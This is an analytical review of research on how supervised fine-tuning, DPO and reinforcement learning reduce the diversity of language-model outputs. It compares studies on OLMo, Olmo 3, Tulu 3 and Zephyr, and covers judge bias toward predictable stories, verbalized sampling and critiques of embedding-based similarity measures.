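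*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and had further SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Zhang and colleagues also measured embedding distances between poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3.

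The table converts their results into the percentage of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage. The last column gives the diversity lost during DPO as a share of what remained after SFT.

| Model and prompts | After SFT | After DPO | After final stage | Share of remaining diversity lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, general requests (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 68% | 59% | 58% | 13% |
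| OLMo-2, prompts chosen to test novelty (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 77% | 65% | 63% | 15% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% | 37% |
| Tulu 3, poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 46% | 24% | – | 48% |

SFT removed more percentage points of diversity than DPO in every row. For Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, however, DPO removed nearly as large a share of the diversity present when it began. Tulu 3 lost 54% of its diversity at SFT and then 48% of the remainder at DPO. Calling SFT "the main site" of the loss therefore depends on counting percentage points rather than proportions. The percentages can't be compared across rows because the measures and prompts differ.

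Part of the apparent loss of diversity at SFT may come from a change in prompt format. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts but put the later stages' prompts in a chat format, which can reduce variety on its own. Nik Khah and Bahreini used one plain format throughout, so a change in format can't explain the drop in surprisal they found at SFT.

Some studies find that the main loss occurs during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Peeperkorn and others in which diversity in storytelling dropped most steeply at DPO. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, so that 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study by Kirk and others in which RLHF reduced diversity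 for summaries but made no meaningful difference for instruction following.

Differences in the breadth of the SFT data can explain why many of these results differ. Think was trained on the outputs of two teacher models and lost 62% of its diversity at SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. SFT on Instruct's broader data restored a median of 40% of the diversity lost in Think's SFT, and DPO then greatly reduced Instruct's diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found a similar effect for survey answers and code: training on more examples moved a model's diversity towards that of the examples, whether it had started too low or too high.

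Two of these studies include results for OLMo-2. Diversity fell by another 13% to 15% at DPO in one study, but the stories did not become more predictable to an outside base model in the other. DPO apparently made answers more alike without making them more conventional, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute the sameness to a concentration on conventional answers. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different prompts and scoring models.

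Raters' taste could also reach a model before preference training. Chatbots often write the example answers for SFT, and developers have usually trained those chatbots on human preferences already. Some of Olmo 3 Instruct's examples came from GPT-4. So a large loss of diversity at SFT doesn't rule out an effect of raters' taste, though the chatbots' narrowness may have other causes. *Character-Name Concentration* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's frequent stories about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. That explains where the model got the cliché, but not why the stories' writers, human or AI, favoured it.

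Likewise, a loss of diversity during DPO isn't necessarily caused by human raters. Olmo 3's preference pairs came mostly from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and the Instruct version added pairs judged by GPT models. The final stage of training can reduce diversity without any raters. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced Olmo 3 Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

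### Variety that was never useful

Some of the lost diversity consisted of incorrect answers, so this preference isn't needed to explain it. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss there reflected a narrower range of correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming benchmark and less than 10% for another.

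In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) compared answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer to filter by. They took five base-model answers per question. On one set of controversial questions, the overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat version. This suggests a serious loss of diversity, but GPT-4 usually rated base-model answers as unhelpful when they contained information that the chat answer lacked.

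The chat model also merged different views into single answers. The base model mostly answered yes or no to questions such as whether talent is inherited, and its answer varied between samples. The chat model tended to present both sides each time. Its answers resembled one another more, but someone who read only one would see a wider range of views. Lake and colleagues conclude that filtering and merging explain most of the apparent loss of diversity.

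This works less well for creative writing, because readers don't usually want several jokes or stories merged into one. On story prompts, the average distance between Olmo 3's answers fell from 0.54 to about 0.20 in both trained versions. A language-model judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A preference for typical text is a plausible reason the stories became more alike, though perhaps not the reason they improved.

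### Judges and reward models

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training gives a model a taste for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. The model from every stage read 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to answering "A" or "B" when asked which was better, and averaged over both display orders. They then fitted

probability of choosing story x = a + b × Δsurprisal + c × Δ(log length)

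where the last term controls for length. A negative b means that the judge leans towards the more predictable story.

| Judge | OLMo-2, value of b | Zephyr, value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| SFT | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final | −0.069 | same model as DPO |

Training hardly moved these judges towards predictable stories. The largest one-sided 95% upper bound on the shift was 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 for pairs with the widest gaps in surprisal. The highest bound per nat is about 7 points, whereas the typicality weight of 0.57 estimated for HelpSteer's raters shifts an even choice by about 14 points per nat. The judges evidently didn't acquire a preference that strong, provided that a judge's probabilities are comparable with people's choices.

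Other preferences changed more. Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled between the base model and DPO. When asked which story was more *creative*, Zephyr's SFT model preferred a copy with the words in scrambled order to the original story 87% of the time. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the "better" question, on which models from every training stage could distinguish a story from its scrambled copy.

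The main weakness of Nik Khah and Bahreini's study is that each pair compared stories from two different training stages. A judge that prefers the later model's stories for some other reason will therefore seem to like or dislike predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini report only that they didn't detect the predicted drift, and they make no claim about whether trained judges favour predictable stories.

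The two authors tried to build cleaner pairs from a single model but couldn't. Raising Zephyr's temperature to 1.3 made its stories less predictable by 0.77 nats per token, but one of them contradicted itself about whether a river existed. The authors read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. With stories like these, a judge may favour the more predictable one only because the other makes no sense.

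The second prediction, though, is about reward models, not chatbots acting as judges. The evidence on reward models is mixed. The one in Tan and colleagues' experiment favoured more probable answers, but the experiment didn't control for quality. Sui's very slightly favoured less probable text. The direction probably depends on whose preferences the reward model learned and what kind of text they were judging.

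### Training on corrected preferences

The third prediction would be the most informative to test, because it changes the supposed cause and leaves the rest of training alone. One way to do this is to fit the reward model with a separate term for likelihood:

log-odds that A is preferred = (r_A − r_B) + α × Δℓ

The chatbot then trains on r without the α term. A second chatbot trains on an ordinary reward model, and the researchers compare the two chatbots' diversity at similar quality. They would have to fix α in advance from a separate experiment, because a large reward model could otherwise learn to recognise probable text and put the preference for it back into r. If α partly reflects clarity, removing it would also teach the chatbot to write less clearly.

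Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, corrected preference data for other biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. A language model estimated the probability D that each recorded choice reflected a bias, and the choice then received the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. The researchers simulated bad data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. A model trained with these weights chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained without them.

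This shows that corrected preferences can change what a model learns, but the method doesn't transfer easily to typicality. The test questions had right answers, so biased choices could be identified. A slight preference for familiar wording would bias nearly every comparison without making any particular choice clearly wrong. Subtracting a fixed amount per nat suits that kind of bias better than discounting suspicious pairs.

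### What verbalized sampling recovers

Verbalized sampling is a prompt that asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues report that it recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity on the poem task with Tulu 3 after DPO. The base model scored 45.4% on their diversity measure, while the DPO model scored 10.8% with an ordinary request and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

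Much of the diversity therefore survives training, and a different request can bring it out. But the success of verbalized sampling doesn't show why one answer came to dominate, because the method should help whether the cause was raters' taste, narrow SFT data or the reward optimisation.

Tulu 3's diversity score with ordinary requests had already fallen to 20.8% after SFT, before any preference training, while verbalized sampling scored around 30% at every stage. Verbalized sampling therefore recovers some diversity that SFT had suppressed.

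The probabilities may not account for most of the increase in diversity either. Zhang and colleagues also asked for a plain list of five answers. The table gives diversity scores averaged across several chatbots.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Share of the gain that a plain list achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 66% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 59% |
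| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 89% |

When a model writes a list, it can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context, unlike answers to separate requests. The results were similar when people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale. The average ratings were 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling.

Asking for improbable text doesn't always produce it. In another attempt to build cleaner pairs, Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for a story that it would give a probability below 10%. These stories were no less predictable to a separate base model than Zephyr's ordinary ones. They think this is because Zephyr wrote melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which is predictable to a base model. Zephyr is a small model and wrote one story at a time, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained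 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from their method as smaller ones.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining. They base this on one intervention: when they suppressed Olmo 3 Think's reasoning, its answers stayed just as similar. The gains from verbalized sampling make the general claim hard to accept.

### How similar is too similar?

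Most of these results rely on distances between embeddings, and Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question what those distances mean in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They re-examined Jiang and colleagues' claim that different chatbots converge on the same answers. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question will look alike against that baseline.

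A fairer comparison is between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison implied. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

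This affects how to read the 66.8% figure, because Zhang and colleagues used the same embedding model and defined diversity as one minus the average similarity. A similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 corresponds to a diversity of 28% to 30%, close to what verbalized sampling achieved with Tulu 3. The base model's diversity was 45.4%, so its poems were less alike than typical answers with different ideas, perhaps because some were off topic. If so, the base model's diversity is the wrong target, and verbalized sampling recovers more than 66.8% of the useful diversity. The comparison is rough because poems and metaphors may score differently.

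Embedding-based diversity scores can also rise without new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. Addressing the model as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' human ratings are some evidence that their gains aren't just changes in wording.

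None of this shows how varied a chatbot's answers should be, since people might also usually compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.
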